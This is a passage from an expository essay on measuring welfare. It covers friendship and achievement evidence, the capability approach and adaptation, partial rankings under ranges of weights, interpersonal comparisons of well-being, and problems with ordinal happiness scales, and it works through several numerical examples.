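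The cut-off also affects the results, because two students who gave each other a 3 and a 2 count as a one-sided friendship, just like two who gave a 5 and a 0. Everyone scored the whole class, so many of these friendships were presumably slight. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often people are wrong about their closest friends. Still, the students expected only 6% of the people they claimed as friends not to claim them in return, and the true figure was several times that.

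There is some evidence that the other person's answer measures something real. Almaatouq and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which people with assigned "buddies" tried to become more active, while their phones recorded their movement. Activity rose more when the buddy was a mutual friend or when only the buddy had called the person a friend. There was no clear effect when only the person had called the buddy a friend. The analysis covered just 76 people, and influence over exercise is a small part of friendship. But a researcher who relied on each person's own list of friends would have counted mutual and unreturned friendships as the same, and missed those that only the buddy reported.

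Time spent together is another check on friendship, though an imperfect one. Tomas's calendar might show that he saw Ben on twenty evenings last year. But colleagues who dislike each other can share an office for forty hours a week, and old friends on different continents may speak only twice a year. Time is better evidence when people chose to spend it together, and better still when they gave something up to do so, as when Ben took a day off to drive Tomas to hospital.

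Other people can also report things that neither friend is in a position to know. Tomas can't hear whether Ben defends him in his absence, but a colleague in the room can. The friendships around two people can also help show whether their own friendship is mutual. Almaatouq and colleagues found that mutual friends tended to have more friends in common than one-sided pairs did. A statistical model that used only the number of shared friends would rank a mutual pair above a one-sided pair about 81% of the time.

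These observations don't yet produce a score such as 8. Suppose Tomas names ten friends and seven of them name him back. The researcher has to decide whether seven mutual friends should score 7 or 8, whether the other three count at all, and whether one friend who would do anything for him is worth five he only sees at parties. She can publish her rule so that anyone can recalculate the score, but choosing the rule takes a value judgement. Mutual naming also doesn't prove friendship, because someone who privately despises Tomas can still name him.

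### What counts as an achievement

Outsiders sometimes know more about a person's achievements than she does. The amateur sleuth who wrongly believed she had solved her case would have reported a success, but the police could have tested her solution against the evidence. Engineers can measure the load that Tomas's bridge carries, and inspectors can check in ten years whether it is still sound. It is harder to say how much of the bridge is his achievement. If two hundred people worked on it, the drawings may show which parts he designed, but not how much credit he deserves for a bridge that someone else would have designed if he hadn't.

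Difficulty is harder to observe than results. Hooker counts difficult achievements as more significant, so a researcher might look at how many people try something and fail. The researcher also needs evidence that skill or effort affects who succeeds, for example that people who practise succeed more often. Without that evidence, winning a lottery would wrongly count as a difficult achievement, because almost everyone who buys a ticket fails to win.

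Even then, failure rates depend on who tries. Suppose 90% of entrants fail to finish a crossword competition open to anyone, and 90% of professional engineers who enter a design competition fail to meet its requirements. The failure rates are the same, although the design competition is probably much harder. To compare the tasks fairly, the researcher would need similar people to attempt both.

Judging an achievement's worth also requires deciding whether difficulty for the individual matters more than difficulty for people in general. Someone recovering from a stroke may need months of effort to walk to the end of the street, while a trained runner finishes a marathon every spring. Doctors and coaches can describe how hard each person worked, but that doesn't settle whether the walk or the marathon contributes more to a life.

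Hooker separates the significance of an achievement from its total benefit to the person. A modest achievement can do someone more good than an impressive one if it brings her more pleasure, deepens her friendships or teaches her more. So an evaluator shouldn't raise Mara's achievement score because her crosswords delight her. That would count the delight twice, since it already counts under pleasure.

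Results and returned friendships are easier to check than feelings because several people can look at the same evidence. But affection is itself a feeling, so it is no easier to check than other feelings. A measure that used only what is easy to check would record Tomas's evenings out and the bridges he finished, but not whether his friends are fond of him.

### What a very large survey asks

Checking friendships is practical in a classroom, where researchers can question everyone. In a national survey, they would have to trace and interview each person's friends, so the largest studies rely on what people report about themselves.

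*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries in the first of five planned annual rounds. Its index contains two questions on each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. For relationships, people rate from 0 to 10 how content they are with their friendships and relationships, and how far these are as satisfying as they would want. Neither question covers how many friends they have or whether those friends would agree. The index has no question about achievement, so Tomas's bridge can affect his score only indirectly, for example by making him feel that what he does is worthwhile.

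Being content with one's friendships is different from having a close friend. The study also asked, outside the index, whether people had an intimate friend. Indonesia had the highest average of the 22 countries on both relationship questions, yet having an intimate friend was one of the four measures on which it ranked lowest compared with its other results. Across all the countries together, people's ratings of their relationships rise with age, while the share who have an intimate friend stays roughly level until 80. Older people may have better friendships, or they may have come to expect less from them. (VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently, so the Indonesian result is only a hint.)

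VanderWeele and colleagues think flourishing has both objective and subjective aspects, and acknowledge that their survey mainly captures the subjective ones. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that an additional questionnaire has since asked about achievement and how much people value each area of flourishing. Researchers could use these answers to estimate levels and weights for the same people, which few studies allow. But both would still rely on self-reports, and the study is losing participants. About 54% took part in the third round, ranging from 13% in Hong Kong to 85% in China.

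### Capabilities, and the trouble with contentment

If people rate their friendships by what they have learned to expect, the ratings may be least reliable for those who expect very little. This problem is one of the main reasons Amartya Sen developed the *capability approach*. He proposed judging how people are doing by their *functionings* (what they actually do and are, such as seeing friends or being well fed) and their *capabilities* (the functionings they could choose). Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who has no food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

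Sen also did not measure welfare by income or possessions, because people need different things to reach the same functioning. In van der Deijl's example, one person can get around in a pair of shoes while another needs a wheelchair, so the same amount of money can leave them with very different lives. Sen distinguishes a person's own welfare from her wider aims, so Tomas's petition for deep-sea fish would count among his aims but not as part of his welfare.

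Sen and his followers don't simply ask people how satisfied they are, because of the *adaptation argument*. A severely deprived person, like the woman who never expected any schooling, may have lowered her hopes so far that she reports being as satisfied as someone whose life is going much better.

A hedonist can object that if this woman really feels as good as Tomas, her life is going as well as his, and that anyone who denies this is assuming that schooling matters in itself. So the adaptation argument doesn't refute hedonism, but it is more effective as a warning about evidence. A person who is often tired and afraid can still say she is satisfied because she has no complaints, and her tiredness and fear should matter to a hedonist too.

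People who accept the argument disagree about how far it goes. Sen has suggested asking people what they value instead of what they want or how happy they are, although he thinks these questions are hard to ask and harder to answer. Martha Nussbaum replies that people can learn not to value what their culture denies them, just as they can learn not to want it. She thinks values may be even easier to shape than desires, since some desires have a biological basis. Hunger, for example, tends to persist whatever someone has been taught about food.

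### Three claims that are hard to combine

Van der Deijl argues that the adaptation argument leaves capability researchers in trouble, because most of them accept three claims:

- Welfare can and should be measured by people's functionings and capabilities.
- It should not be measured by people's own ratings of their lives or their stated preferences.
- The same functioning or capability can add more to one person's welfare than to another's.

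Suppose Mara and her neighbour are both free to travel. Mara finds travelling exhilarating, while her neighbour would rather stay at home. An observer can confirm from public evidence that both have the money, health and passports to travel. But to find out whether this freedom adds more to Mara's welfare, the observer has to learn about Mara in particular, usually by asking her.

Sen writes a person's welfare as *v*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ), where *b*ᵢ is the list of person *i*'s functionings and capabilities and *v*ᵢ is the function that turns the list into an amount of welfare. The subscript on *v* means that the items on the list can have different weights for Mara and her neighbour. A researcher can learn a good deal about *b* by observation, but to find *v* she needs to know what matters to each person.

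The three claims could all be true, since people could have personal weights that nobody can discover. Van der Deijl's objection is that, in practice, there is no feasible and plausible way to find these weights without relying on the reports that researchers should distrust according to the adaptation argument.

One way to set the weights is to estimate them from life satisfaction. Van der Deijl describes a 2009 study in which Paul Anand and colleagues measured the capabilities on Nussbaum's list and judged the relevance of each by how much it contributed to people's life satisfaction. A later study allowed this contribution to vary between people. Critics such as Henry Richardson objected that this gives up a central part of the capability approach. The objection has force because adaptation can distort weights as well as ratings. Suppose women who went to school rate their lives 7 on average,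 and otherwise similar women who didn't go, and never expected to, also average 7. The estimated weight for schooling will be zero. The ICECAP-A has a milder version of this problem because its weights come from the public's preferences.

Researchers could instead ask people who know the person well. A mother may notice that work in a dirty factory is wearing her daughter down, even though the daughter insists she is fine. Asking the mother would give personal weights without using the daughter's own rating. But a whole community can adapt to deprivation and may consider whoever suffers least to be doing well. It can also impose its own values. Van der Deijl gives the example of someone in a conservative religious community who has recently acknowledged that she is gay. She may rightly think her life is going better, while everyone around her thinks it is going worse.

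A third possibility is to let the weights differ between broad groups, such as children, adults and the elderly. That would cover some real differences, but it wouldn't explain why Mara loves travelling more than her neighbour, who may be the same age.

Van der Deijl concludes that measuring welfare is practically infeasible for anyone who keeps all three claims. Capability researchers could accept that welfare can't be measured, give everyone the same weights, or allow people's own judgements back in. The last option seems best, at least for people like Mara. The adaptation argument gives us reason to distrust what people say about goods they have never had or never been allowed to hope for. It is a much weaker reason to distrust Mara when she compares pleasure with friendship, since she has had both and could have more of either.

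Van der Deijl replies in advance that nobody has explained why adaptation should undermine some of a person's judgements but not others. A partial answer is to check the person's circumstances. Other people can investigate whether a woman has been to school, whether she could have gone, and whether women like her change their minds after going. This is only a partial answer because schooling may change what a woman values, not just inform her, much as business school would have changed Paul the artist. It also doesn't help the woman who never expected to go to school, because we have reason to distrust judgements like hers.

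### A standard for claims on other people

In her case someone else has to say how much schooling matters. Some philosophers have argued for a standard that people with different ideas of the good life could all accept, so the judgment needn't depend on one evaluator's strong intuition.

In 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out that how strongly someone wants a thing is a poor guide to how strong a claim he has on other people's help. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim to help with the monument isn't stronger than a claim to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon called the strength of such claims their *urgency*. He suggested that people may construct a standard of urgency for moral argument, because they need a way to justify their demands to others whose preferences differ from theirs.

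John Rawls developed a similar idea for a whole society in 1982. He proposed comparing citizens' situations by their *primary goods*: basic rights and liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers attached to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Citizens need these whatever their aims, so they can agree to use them as a common standard without agreeing about religion or the best way to live. Rawls imagined one person content with milk, bread and beans, and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought the second person had no claim to a larger income, because citizens can take responsibility for their tastes.

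Primary goods are appealing as a measure because anyone can check Tomas's income and legal rights without finding out how much he enjoys his dinner. But Sen's objection about the wheelchair applies to income, since some people will need more of the same primary goods to live equally well.

Both philosophers were also asking what people may demand from each other, not how well each person's life is going. Rawls said that primary goods do not measure satisfaction. The believer could be right that the monument would improve his life more than a good diet would, even if his neighbours have no duty to help him build it. A government may therefore have good reason to use a public standard that ranks some people's welfare wrongly.

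Alexandrova writes about the measurement of welfare itself. She discusses claims about causes or correlations in which at least one term depends on a value judgement, which she calls *mixed claims*. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. To test it, researchers need both evidence about commuters and a view about what well-being is. Alexandrova sees two dangers in such claims. Researchers may fail to notice the values they rely on, or they may impose their values on the people they study. She proposes three rules.

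The rule that researchers should state their value assumptions mainly helps them notice assumptions they would otherwise miss. Alexandrova also wants researchers to acknowledge that there are alternatives, and that disagreement over which to choose is partly about values, not just about which questionnaire is more convenient.

Her next rule is to check whether the result holds on other views of welfare. Good measures of children's welfare, she hopes, pass this test, because they record conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, which most theories favour. The effect of income is a harder case. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that higher incomes kept improving people's evaluations of their lives, but beyond a certain point did not improve their feelings. (A 2023 paper that Kahneman co-wrote found that, for most people, feelings do keep improving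 with income. Whether a result holds on several theories is itself partly a question for research.)

When the result does depend on the theory, Alexandrova's last rule is to consult the people concerned. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics published its proposed areas of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing, whether each area had the right scope, and whether objective and subjective measures were well balanced. The final version included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with life expectancy and educational achievement.

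Alexandrova would go further and use *deliberative polls*. In an ordinary deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public receives information from experts and discusses a question in small groups with trained moderators. She would also include philosophers or other scholars of well-being, the researchers doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results, and people the resulting policies will affect. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

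Unlike surveys that ask people what they think welfare is, a deliberative poll lets participants hear objections before they answer. It may also expose adapted values, if someone who never expected schooling meets people who did. But, as in a survey, everyone may share the same bias, and confident speakers may persuade others for bad reasons. Alexandrova claims only that the result has some legitimacy and deserves some trust from those who were heard, not that welfare is whatever the group decides.

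The British consultation was also easier than it looks, because the statisticians could deal with much of the disagreement by adding measures to the list. That doesn't work for weights, because if one participant thinks pleasure should carry 20% of the total weight and another thinks 60%, the group can't adopt both.

No single set of weights can fit everyone. Suppose a poll gives friendship half the weight. A contented hermit who has thought carefully about how she wants to live will get a low score, and she may reasonably ask why strangers' opinions should determine how well her life is going. Van der Deijl quotes the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's warning about "the tyranny of the majority". The problem is less serious when the measure guides spending on schools and hospitals than when an official uses it to tell the hermit that she is badly off.

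### Rankings that survive disagreement

People may not need to agree on exact weights. Sen thinks it would be equally extraordinary if we could compare every pair of lives or none at all. He therefore expects a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs of lives and leaves others unranked.

Mara's scores for pleasure, friendship and achievement are 8, 3 and 2, and Tomas's are 5, 8 and 7. Let *p* be the share of the total weight that goes to pleasure, with the rest divided between friendship and achievement in any proportion. Mara leads by 3 points on pleasure and trails by 5 on each of the others, so her lead over Tomas is

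3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5.

This is positive only if *p* is more than 0.625. Three people who give pleasure 20%, 40% and 60% of the weight disagree a great deal, but all rank Tomas first, by 3.4, 1.8 and 0.2 points. They also don't need to agree on how to split the remaining weight between friendship and achievement, because Tomas is ahead by the same amount on both.

The agreement does not extend to hedonists, who give pleasure all the weight and so put Mara first. If the group wants a ranking that hedonists can also accept, it has to leave Mara and Tomas unranked. Excluding weights on pleasure above 62.5% is a value judgement, but a much less demanding one than choosing a single weight, and anyone who rejects it can see exactly where they disagree.

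Adding a third person shows why the ranking is only partial. Suppose Ines scores 7 for pleasure, 6 for friendship and 4 for achievement, and the group agrees only that pleasure should have between 20% and 60% of the weight. Each person's lead over another changes linearly with the weights, so we only need to check the most extreme weights the group allows.

| Share for pleasure | Where the rest goes | Mara | Tomas | Ines |
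|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All to friendship | 4.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 20% | All to achievement | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 60% | All to friendship | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 60% | All to achievement | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Tomas and Ines are both ahead of Mara in every row, so the group can conclude that she is the worst off. Tomas leads Ines in two rows, trails her in one and ties with her in another, so their order is still undecided. The group needs to narrow the range of weights only if it has to choose between Tomas and Ines.

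Some comparisons need no agreement about weights. If one person scores higher than another on every good, she is ahead whatever the weights are, as long as each good counts for something. Sen thinks this *dominance* covers the most important cases in practice. Van der Deijl doubts it, because on a long list of goods almost everyone will be ahead on something. A poor person in an Indian slum may have closer family ties than a wealthy New Yorker, so dominance would leave the two unranked, which he would find disappointing.

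A range of weights avoids that result, because the New Yorker needn't be ahead on everything to count as better off. She only has to be ahead under every set of weights that the group considers reasonable. Van der Deijl has another objection, which also applies to dominance. If two people have the same poor housing but one has more freedom to travel, she has the better set of capabilities. Yet if she prefers to stay at home and the other person loves travelling, the other person may have the better life. The comparison goes wrong because the same freedom is worth different amounts to them.

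Errors in the levels can also move the boundary. Suppose that asking Tomas's friends reduces his friendship score from 8 to 6. His lead over Mara on friendship is then only 3 points, so the ranking can now depend on how the rest of the weight is divided. If all of it goes to achievement, Mara still ranks first only if pleasure gets more than 62.5% of the weight. If all of it goes to friendship, pleasure needs only a little over 50%. A group that had agreed to give pleasure 40% would rank Tomas first with either score, so it needn't argue about his friends. If the group had given pleasure 55%, checking his friendships could change the ranking.

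In the Global Flourishing Study, for example, VanderWeele and colleagues take no firm position on whether financial security is part of welfare or only a means to it, so they publish national averages both with and without the two questions about it. Mexico leads Israel by 8.19 to 8.00 without those questions, but trails it by 7.64 to 7.87 with them. These averages imply that Mexico leads only if financial security has less than about 8% of the total weight, and it has 17% when all twelve questions count equally. Japan comes last in both versions, and would stay below Turkey, the next lowest, unless financial security had nearly half the weight. These calculations take the national averages at face value, which VanderWeele and colleagues advise against because of differences in language and in how people use the scale.

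Ranges of weights also offer a limited way to keep all three of the claims that van der Deijl finds hard to combine. So far the group has applied the same weights to Mara and Tomas. Suppose instead that each has their own weights, which nobody has asked about, but that neither gives pleasure more than half the total weight. By her own weights, Mara scores at most 8 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5, with half the weight on pleasure and half on friendship. By his own weights, Tomas scores at least 5 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.5 = 6, with half on pleasure and half on achievement. Tomas is therefore ahead whatever their weights are within that limit.

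If either of them might give pleasure a weight as high as 60%, the comparison no longer works, because Mara could score 6.0 and Tomas 5.8. The limit also needs a source, such as a deliberative poll or evidence about people in general. And the comparison still assumes that a point is worth as much to Mara as to Tomas. Making each person's weights add up to 100% doesn't show that it is.

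## Putting different people on one scale

Every comparison of Mara and Tomas so far has assumed that a point is worth the same to both. In the count of momentary feelings, her day came to 20 points and his to 8. But Tomas may feel things more strongly. If his pleasures and pains are three times as intense as hers with the same score, his day is worth 24 of her points, and he had the better day. Mara stays ahead only if he feels things less than two and a half times as strongly as she does.

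### Robbins's objection

In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show which of two people gets more satisfaction from their income. Suppose one man earns £1,000 a year and another earns £2,000, and two economists disagree about which is more satisfied with his income. They could ask the men, but each might claim to be the more satisfied. They could test the men's blood, but that wouldn't measure satisfaction. Economists could find out which of two goods one man preferred by offering him both and watching what he took, but Robbins saw no similar test for comparing the satisfaction of two people.

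Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reports that Robbins called comparisons of well-being between people "purely normative", with no "scientific content", but accepted that normative analysis had an important role in economics. So Robbins could favour helping the poor, even though he denied that science could show they would gain more than the rich would lose.

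Amartya Sen replied that rough comparisons can be obvious even if precise ones are impossible. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero gained 10 points on his own scale and 500,000 other people each lost 10 on theirs. The fire did more good than harm only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 500,000 of an average Roman's. Nobody can measure the true ratio, but hardly anyone would believe it is that high. Pivato adds that many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief, need only comparisons as rough as this.

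The example shows that people are confident about some comparisons, but it doesn't explain what justifies their confidence.

### Similar minds

In 1955, John Harsanyi justified comparing different people's welfare on the grounds that human beings are much alike. Suppose Mara and Tomas each touch a hot pan, pull away equally fast, swear equally loudly and want the same dose of painkiller. Claiming that his burn hurts ten times as much as hers would add a hidden difference that explains nothing. Where people visibly differ, for example in taste or education, Harsanyi would first allow for those differences and then assume that their reactions are otherwise about the same.

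Harsanyi admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. He regarded it as a principle of scientific method, like preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. It concerns how strongly people feel, not what is good for them, so it isn't a value judgement. Observations can still count against it in a particular case. If Tomas always needed twice the usual dose of painkiller, we would have some reason to think that burns hurt him more.

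The argument is strong for burns, because most people's bodies respond to heat in much the same way, but weaker for career satisfaction. If Tomas comes from a family that never complains, he may show less dissatisfaction than Mara while feeling just as much. Harsanyi would adjust for Tomas's upbringing, but his principle doesn't determine the size of the adjustment.

Pivato argues that people already compare different minds whenever they compare themselves with their younger selves. A woman who says she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two people with different tastes and personalities. This is a good reply to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless. It gives less reason to trust comparisons with other people, because she remembers being a teenager but has no memory of being someone else.

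One of Pivato's models therefore assumes only that people can compare themselves accurately with minds close to their own, and links these comparisons into chains. Mara might compare herself with her sister, the sister with a colleague, and so on to Tomas. Errors can build up along the chain. If each of four links could be wrong by 20%, the whole comparison could be wrong by a factor of about two. Mara's lead of 20 to 8 is large enough to withstand an error of that size, but a lead of 10 to 8 would not be. The model also requires different chains between the same two people to give consistent results, and they may not.

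### Setting everyone's best life at 1

A preference theorist can't rely on similar feelings, because people's preferences can come true without their feeling anything. One alternative is the *zero–one rule*, which gives everyone's best possible life a score of 1 and everyone's worst a score of 0. Gambles fix the scores in between, as they did for Paul the artist. If Mara's present life scores 0.7 and Tomas's scores 0.6, the rule implies that she is better off. (The ICECAP-A questionnaire fixes the ends of its scale in a similar way.)

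In 1995, Hausman argued that if welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, something like this rule is the only defensible way to compare people. How frustrated someone feels is a fact about her feelings, so we can compare only how close each person has come to the top of her own ranking. But he also thought the rule gives unacceptable comparisons of welfare, and he took this as a reason to reject preference theory.

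Cases that support him are easy to find. Suppose Mara is easygoing and would be fairly content in almost any life, while Tomas would find his best life wonderful and his worst unbearable. The rule treats the distance from worst life to best as equal for both, so it implies that if we could move only one of them from worst to best, it wouldn't matter which one we chose.

The scores also depend on which lives count as possible. If only the lives actually open to a person count, the woman who never expected any schooling scores 1 as long as her life is the best of the bad ones open to her. If every imaginable life counts, there may be no best life to score as 1. The rule therefore needs a justification, most likely a value judgement, such as that everyone's full range of satisfaction should count equally.

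The philosopher Christian List accepted in 2003 that evidence alone can't determine how to convert one person's scale into another's. He compared the problem with W. V. Quine's argument that a linguist could write conflicting translation manuals for an unknown language that all fit everything its speakers say and do. Similarly, Tomas's choices fit both his present scores and scores ten times as large.

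List argued that we can still choose between the possibilities without being arbitrary. We can make a value judgement that certain situations count equally for everyone, as the zero–one rule does. Or we can assume a fixed link between welfare and something observable, so that the same sign indicates the same amount of welfare in everyone. Harsanyi's assumption about similar minds provides such a link. The data can't supply the value judgement or the link, but once people accept one of them, they can check the rest of the comparison in public.

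### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi also proposed a procedure for comparing people's welfare. An observer imagines being Mara, with both her circumstances and her tastes, then being Tomas, with his, and asks which she would rather be. The observer's choices between gambles on such lives then show how much better one life is than another. Harsanyi expected that everyone who did this properly would agree.

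In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) keeps the idea of ranking different people's lives but rejects this procedure. He sees no particular reason to expect agreement, and notes that choices between gambles may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as the size of the gains.

Adler also doubts that anyone can coherently prefer to *be* someone else. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to choose between Cleopatra's life and Shakespeare's. Sue could have been rich or imprisoned, but she plausibly couldn't have been born in the first century BC, because anyone born then would have been a different person. If she ignores such impossible details, she may leave out something that affected how well Cleopatra's life went.

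Sue might also choose for reasons that have nothing to do with welfare. Adler imagines five people whose incomes run from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who cares equally about all five has no preference about which of them to be, since the five incomes stay the same whichever person the observer is. But the person with $20,000 is presumably worse off than the person with $100,000.

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, Sue cares only about Cleopatra and asks which life she wants for her. She can't compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare this way, because nobody can care only about one person and only about another at the same time. Instead, she uses the views about welfare that guide her sympathy to judge directly which of them is better off. Adler suggests that one person is at least as well off as another if and only if all such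 observers think so. If some think Mara is better off and others think Tomas is, the two remain unranked.

Adler explains who is better off by who people *think* is better off. This may seem circular, but he replies that we explain colour in a similar way, since a red object is one that looks red to normal observers. He accepts that his account is "not value-free". What the observers think is an empirical question that researchers can answer by survey, but each observer's answer is a value judgement. The analogy with colour is also weaker than it looks, because most people agree about which tomatoes are red, while a hedonist and someone who admires achievement can know everything about Mara and Tomas and still disagree about who is better off.

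### Why happiness scores may not rank two groups

Robbins's objection also applies to comparisons of average happiness scores, which have another problem even if everyone uses the scale the same way. Suppose people rate their happiness 1, 2 or 3. The three members of group A answer 1, 3 and 3, and the three members of group B all answer 2. Group A has the higher average, 2.33 to 2. But the numbers may show only the order of the answers, not the distances between them. If the middle answer stands for a happiness of 2.9 instead of 2, group B has the higher average, 2.9 to 2.33.

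Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that almost any ranking of two groups by average happiness can be reversed. One reason is that each answer covers a range of feelings. Some people who answer "not too happy" may be slightly gloomy and others desperate. Bond and Lang gave an example of this effect in their 2015 talk of the same name.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
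|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A can be less happy than group B on average even though its answers look happier. Suppose happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and everyone switches from one answer to the next at the same two points, 0 and 1. Group A has more people giving the top answer than group B and just as many giving the bottom one, so its curve must be wider. A wider curve also reaches further down, so A's unhappy members are unhappier than B's. The averages are then −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B.

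Without any assumption about the curve, researchers can be sure that A has the higher average only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. If even one person in A gave the lowest answer, that person could be miserable enough to pull A's average below B's. In the paper's empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known topics, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and never found these conditions met.

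Bond and Lang then asked how lopsided happiness would have to be to reverse each of the nine results. One result came from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that gave American families in very poor neighbourhoods vouchers to move to better-off ones. Of those who moved, 26% later said they were very happy and 17% not too happy, compared with 24% and 29% of similar people in the control group. By their formula, the control group has the higher average happiness if a few extremely happy people pull its average above about the group's 70th percentile. The average American income is at the 74th percentile of incomes, so the result could reverse even if happiness were no more lopsided than income.

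This shows that the answers alone don't prove that moving made people happier on average. But it gives no reason to think that happiness is distributed like income.

All these calculations also assume that everyone switches answers at the same levels of happiness. With only three possible answers, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or just call themselves "very happy" more readily. With four or more, Bond and Lang could test whether groups used the scale the same way, and they rejected that assumption in every test. But the tests assume that happiness follows a bell curve or a related skewed curve, so a wrong assumption about the curve could also explain the results.

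### How far the scale would have to stretch

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked how unevenly people would have to space their answers before a published result reversed. They measured unevenness from 0, when all the gaps between answers are equal, to 1, when the whole difference lies in a single gap. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its maximum possible value.

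If the middle answer on the three-point scale stands for 2.9, the gaps on either side of it are 1.9 and 0.1, and the unevenness is 0.9. Groups A and B tie when the middle answer stands for 2⅓, an unevenness of only 0.33.

Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to find out how uneven people's scales are. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then arranged the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness was 0.17 after adjustments, and about 36% said they had wanted equal gaps. In another test, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which produced an unevenness of 0.14. So reversing the order of A and B requires about twice the typical unevenness, if people treat a three-point scale much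 as they treat an eleven-point one.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. Stretching the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but realistic stretching could reverse only about 25%. Most of these estimates were for background factors and didn't appear in the papers. Realistic stretching reversed almost none of the statistically significant main findings.

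The sizes of effects are much less certain. In one standard analysis of American data, a person with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the scale is stretched in realistic ways, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Such surveys are therefore much more reliable as evidence that unemployment is bad for people than as evidence of how much a government should spend to prevent it.

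These tests don't resolve Robbins's objection, because they concern the gaps between one person's answers. If Tomas rates everything two points higher than Mara does, both scales can still be perfectly even.

### Response times and medians

Response times may reveal differences between people who give the same answer. In 2023, the economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the fact that people decide faster when a decision isn't close. Someone in despair should choose "not too happy" faster than someone who only just falls into that category. If the unhappy members of group A answer faster than those of group B, that is evidence they are further below the cut-off.

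In Liu and Netzer's online survey, the usual assumptions about the curve failed in some cases, but the evidence overall supported the conclusions researchers normally draw. The method needs to allow for personality, since a decisive person may answer quickly however she feels.

Researchers could also compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes. The median answer is 3 in group A and 2 in group B, so A stays ahead no matter where the middle answer falls between the other two. Oparina and Srisuma point out that a bell curve's median equals its mean, so many published results still hold if readers interpret them as results about medians.

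But a median ignores how unhappy the unhappiest people are. Group A's median is 3 even if its 1 stands for agony. A hedonist who wants to add up everyone's happiness can't accept that. And if the members of A give higher numbers than the members of B for the same feelings, comparing medians doesn't help.

### The same life, rated twice

To find out whether Mara's 6 and Tomas's 8 mean different things, researchers can ask both of them to rate the same thing. One method is the *anchoring vignette*, which *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) credits to Gary King and colleagues. Participants read about an imaginary person and rate that person's well-being as well as their own.

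Suppose Mara rates her satisfaction with her own life 6, and Tomas rates his 8. They then read about Ana, who has a steady job, a few good friends and a bad knee. Mara rates Ana's satisfaction with her life 5, and Tomas rates it 7. If Tomas rates everything two points higher than Mara would, his own 8 is a 6 on her scale, the same as her rating of herself.

One description isn't enough to establish this, because Tomas's scale may be stretched instead of shifted. If he and Mara agree about what a 0 is, his 8 corresponds to 8 × 5/7, or about 5.7, on her scale, and she is ahead. If they agree about what a 10 is, he places himself two thirds as far from the top as he places Ana, so his 8 corresponds to about 6.7 on Mara's scale, and he is ahead.

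A second description can help us choose between the conversions. If Mara rates another life 2 and Tomas rates it 4, the two-point shift fits both descriptions, while the other conversions would turn his 4 into a 2.9 or a 0. A shift affects comparisons of who is worse off, but not of who has gained more. If Tomas rises from 6 to 8 and Mara from 4 to 6, they have gained the same amount.

It is harder to tell whether Mara and Tomas use the scale differently or disagree about Ana's life. Tomas may rate her higher because he thinks good friends make up for a bad knee. If so, taking two points off his rating to correct for a habit of giving high numbers would remove a real difference between his values and Mara's.

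Questions about plain facts avoid this difficulty. In 2023, Benjamin and colleagues published a study of *calibration questions*, which are designed to have the same correct answer for everyone. A question could ask everyone to rate how dark the same grey circle is from 0 to 100. If Tomas gives a higher number than Mara, he may give higher numbers in general. The researchers found substantial differences in how about 3,350 online workers used scales, and these differences were related to the workers' backgrounds. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results about well-being but not others.

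The correction assumes that people use numbers for circles much as they do for their own lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite this study as evidence that people's habits in using numbers carry over from one subject to another. But even a perfect correction would only show how Mara and Tomas turn their judgements into numbers. If Tomas feels everything three times as strongly as Mara does, he may still agree with her about the circle and about Ana.

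### Whether feelings are easier to compare than preferences

Hedonists have some advantage here. There is presumably a fact about whether Tomas's burn hurts more than Mara's, even if nobody can be certain of it, and evidence about nerves, behaviour and painkillers bears on the answer. It is much less clear that there is a fact about whether his preferences are stronger than hers, since multiplying all his scores by ten wouldn't change his choices. A preference theorist could compare how intensely each of them feels their desires, but would then be comparing feelings, as a hedonist does.

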